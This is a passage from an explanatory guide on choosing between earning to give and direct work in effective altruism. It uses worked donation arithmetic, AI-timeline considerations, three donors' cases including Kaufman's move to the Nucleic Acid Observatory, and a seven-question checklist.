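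That calculation works only for posts that are hard to fill. If the runner-up would do nearly as well as a candidate who could do more good by donating, the candidate shouldn't take the job. She also has little reason to apply, except to find out what the employer thinks of her.

### Should most people earn to give?

In a recent exchange between two bloggers, one argued that earning to give should be the default for most people. She wrote that modern economies are productive because people specialise, so most people should get very good at something lucrative and pay specialists to do good. She had met many people at a conference who wanted jobs in effective altruism, and she asked why they believed they would be unusually good at them.

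Her example is a technology worker in London who spends €45,000 a year. If the worker takes home €55,000, they can donate €10,000. If they take home €100,000, they can donate €55,000, and if they take home €200,000, they can donate €155,000. Because their living costs stay the same, a raise from €55,000 to €100,000 less than doubles their pay but makes their donation five and a half times as large. She admits that few people in London take home €200,000.

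The case for earning to give is much weaker for the worker on €55,000. Based on the 2024 survey of effective altruism leaders, a donor needs to give $29,600 a year to match a junior direct job. Giving €10,000 falls well short of that, while giving €55,000 easily exceeds it. Earning to give is therefore a good default for people who can become high earners, but a poor one for an average professional who has an offer for a direct job.

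Some of her readers thought she underestimated how much the quality of a hire matters. One who worked at Giving What We Can was confident that some software developers who never applied would have done the job much better. If good candidates assume somebody else will fill a post, it may go to someone much weaker than any of them.

A second blogger replied that advanced AI is coming soon, which weakens the case for earning to give. The blogger expects employees of Anthropic and other investors in AI to soon have billions of dollars to give, so ordinary donations will matter less. AI may also take over the technology worker's job within two to six years. If it does, she will have donated perhaps $100,000 to $300,000 in total, instead of the roughly $1 million she had hoped to give over her career.

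The second blogger recommends learning skills that will stay useful alongside powerful AI, such as good judgement and the ability to direct other people's work. She also thinks creating a direct job does much more good than taking one. For example, a researcher could use an ordinary academic post to work on a neglected problem, at no cost to the movement's donors.

The first blogger accepted the point about Anthropic's money but doubted that AI powerful enough to transform the economy was coming soon. She had already made an exception for AI safety in a footnote, because the field needs very good people and money alone can't supply them. The two therefore disagree less about AI safety than their posts suggest.

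Short timelines also weaken the case for some direct work. If AI can soon do a programmer's job, it may soon do much of a junior safety researcher's job too. People who need retraining would also spend much of the remaining time on it. If the engineer had only four years to reduce the risk and needed to study without pay for two of them, her two years of direct work would be worth 2 × $250,000 = $500,000. If she instead kept her commercial job for all four years, and each dollar she gave did half as much good after the first year, earning to give would be worth $300,000 + (3 × $150,000) − (4 × $20,000) = $670,000.

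If she could start the direct job immediately, it would be worth $1 million, and she should take it. Short timelines therefore favour direct work for people who already have the skills, and donating for many who would need years to learn them.

### Three people with different answers

Kaufman, an engineer, went back to Google in 2017 because he couldn't find direct work that suited him. *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* explains that by 2022 much more money was available and he had found a direct-work job he could do in person in Boston. He had also long doubted that people trying to prevent global catastrophes could tell whether their work was helping, and he thought it was easier to tell in some areas of pandemic work.

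Kaufman's decision took ten weeks. *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2022) begins the timeline with a weekend conversation among friends in late March. He then wrote to people in the field, including a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, read the introductory material they suggested, and talked seriously with three organisations. He gave notice at Google on 24 May, when he had three strong options, and chose one on 4 June. He had been a staff engineer managing a team of four, so his search probably went faster than a recent graduate's would.

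One of his reasons for moving weakened five months later, when FTX collapsed, but he still thinks he was right. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, he writes that many projects mainly need dedicated people to start them, and that he would be excited for others to switch. He also considers his work on pandemics more urgent because AI can increasingly replace the advice of expert virologists.

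His job also has to make up for the large drop in the couple's donations. Going by the 2024 survey's rough values for senior hires, the switch was worthwhile if SecureBio would have struggled to find someone else, but probably wasn't if it had an almost equally good candidate.

A London trader stayed in trading, and he and his wife have given away £1.5 million in ten years, 46% of their pre-tax income. They have three children and still spend more than most British households. About half of their donations went to reducing global poverty and 45% to building the effective altruism community, so AI safety received little directly.

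One man who earns to give enjoys his work, which he says resembles the games he plays in his spare time. Before he heard of earning to give, he thought he had to choose between being useful and being happy. Without the idea, he would probably have made his money and retired by 30, so few of his donations would have happened. He has a strong comparative advantage in earning, and there is no obvious direct job he would do equally well.

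He burned out in 2018, which greatly reduced his later income. He also began saving more because the movement kept stressing its need for talent, and he wanted to be able to afford a large pay cut if he switched. Other members increasingly treated earning to give as odd, and around 2021 he was tempted to keep his money if they thought it was worthless. Advice aimed at flexible graduates had discouraged him, though he was probably right to keep earning.

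If people dislike their work and earn to give only out of duty, he advises them to stop. Kaufman, who also enjoyed his commercial jobs, gives similar advice.

**The very high earner.** In March 2025, someone making several hundred thousand dollars a month asked LessWrong users how to reduce the risk from AI. The post, *I make several million dollars per year and have hundreds of thousands of followers*, describes a young person with about $2 million, plenty of free time and an audience of mostly small-business owners.

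This person can follow both paths, because the income takes little time to earn. Many replies recommended using the audience as well as the money, for example by publishing a serious essay about AI risk under a real name. Others suggested becoming a grantmaker. One reader thought about $400,000 might buy a place among those who make quick grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a newcomer could see the applications and hear how experienced funders judge them.

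The replies also showed how hard it is for a newcomer to judge advice. Several people recommended their own projects, including genetic enhancement of human intelligence and a plan to align AI by leading it to Buddhist enlightenment. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety, wrote that neither his fund nor anyone else did a great job of finding and checking projects. He suggested spending a few hours choosing one or two groups, publicly asking for criticism of them, and repeating this until one withstood the criticism.

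Careful study of where to give is worthwhile for large donors. If a person donates $2 million a year and study makes the gifts 20% more effective, the study is worth $400,000 a year. For someone who donates $20,000, the same improvement is worth only $4,000, so relying on a fund or a donor lottery makes more sense.

### Questions to ask before choosing

Someone deciding between the two paths can work through the following questions in order. Answers to the early ones can rule out a path and save time on the rest.

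1. Would the paid job do serious harm? Describe what the job would speed up or damage, and ask someone who has no stake in the employer to criticise the description. If the harm looks serious, compare direct work with a less harmful paid job instead.

2. Is there a direct job I could do well within about a year? Talk to several people who do the work, as Kaufman did, and try a small project over a few weekends. Then apply for a range of jobs before resigning from the current one. A trial task can also show whether the daily work is bearable. Someone who gets no offers can keep earning and try again after gaining the missing experience.

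3. What would happen if I turned the offer down? Ask the employer how good its next-best candidate is, and whether it would otherwise leave the post empty. If the runner-up is nearly as good, ask what that person would probably do instead. The answers give *V* and *D*, and so the donation needed to match the job.

4. How much would I really donate? For six months, live on the salary that the direct job would pay and give away the rest. This tests both paths at once, because it shows whether the person gives as much as planned and whether they could afford to switch. Someone who expected to donate $100,000 a year and manages $20,000 should use the lower figure.

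5. Can I find a good use for the money? Make a few small gifts, write down what each should achieve, and check a year later. Before each one, ask the group what it would do with the money and whether a large funder is about to pay for the same thing. If nothing looks better than the nonprofit offering the job, treat *m* as 1.

6. Does the answer depend on when powerful AI arrives? Repeat the comparison for five years and for 20, including any years of training and a fall in the value of later donations. If the better path changes, a person who can already do useful direct work has good reason to start now, while someone early in their career can choose a job that builds skills for either path.

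7. Could I keep this up? A contributor to EA Forum's *Effective giving* page calls earning to give lonely, because a donor is lucky to have even one colleague doing the same. Joining a group of donors or taking a temporary pledge would show whether company helps. For a direct job, spend time with the team and ask former employees why they left. Then set a date to go through the questions again, perhaps every two years, or sooner if funding changes sharply or a suitable job appears.
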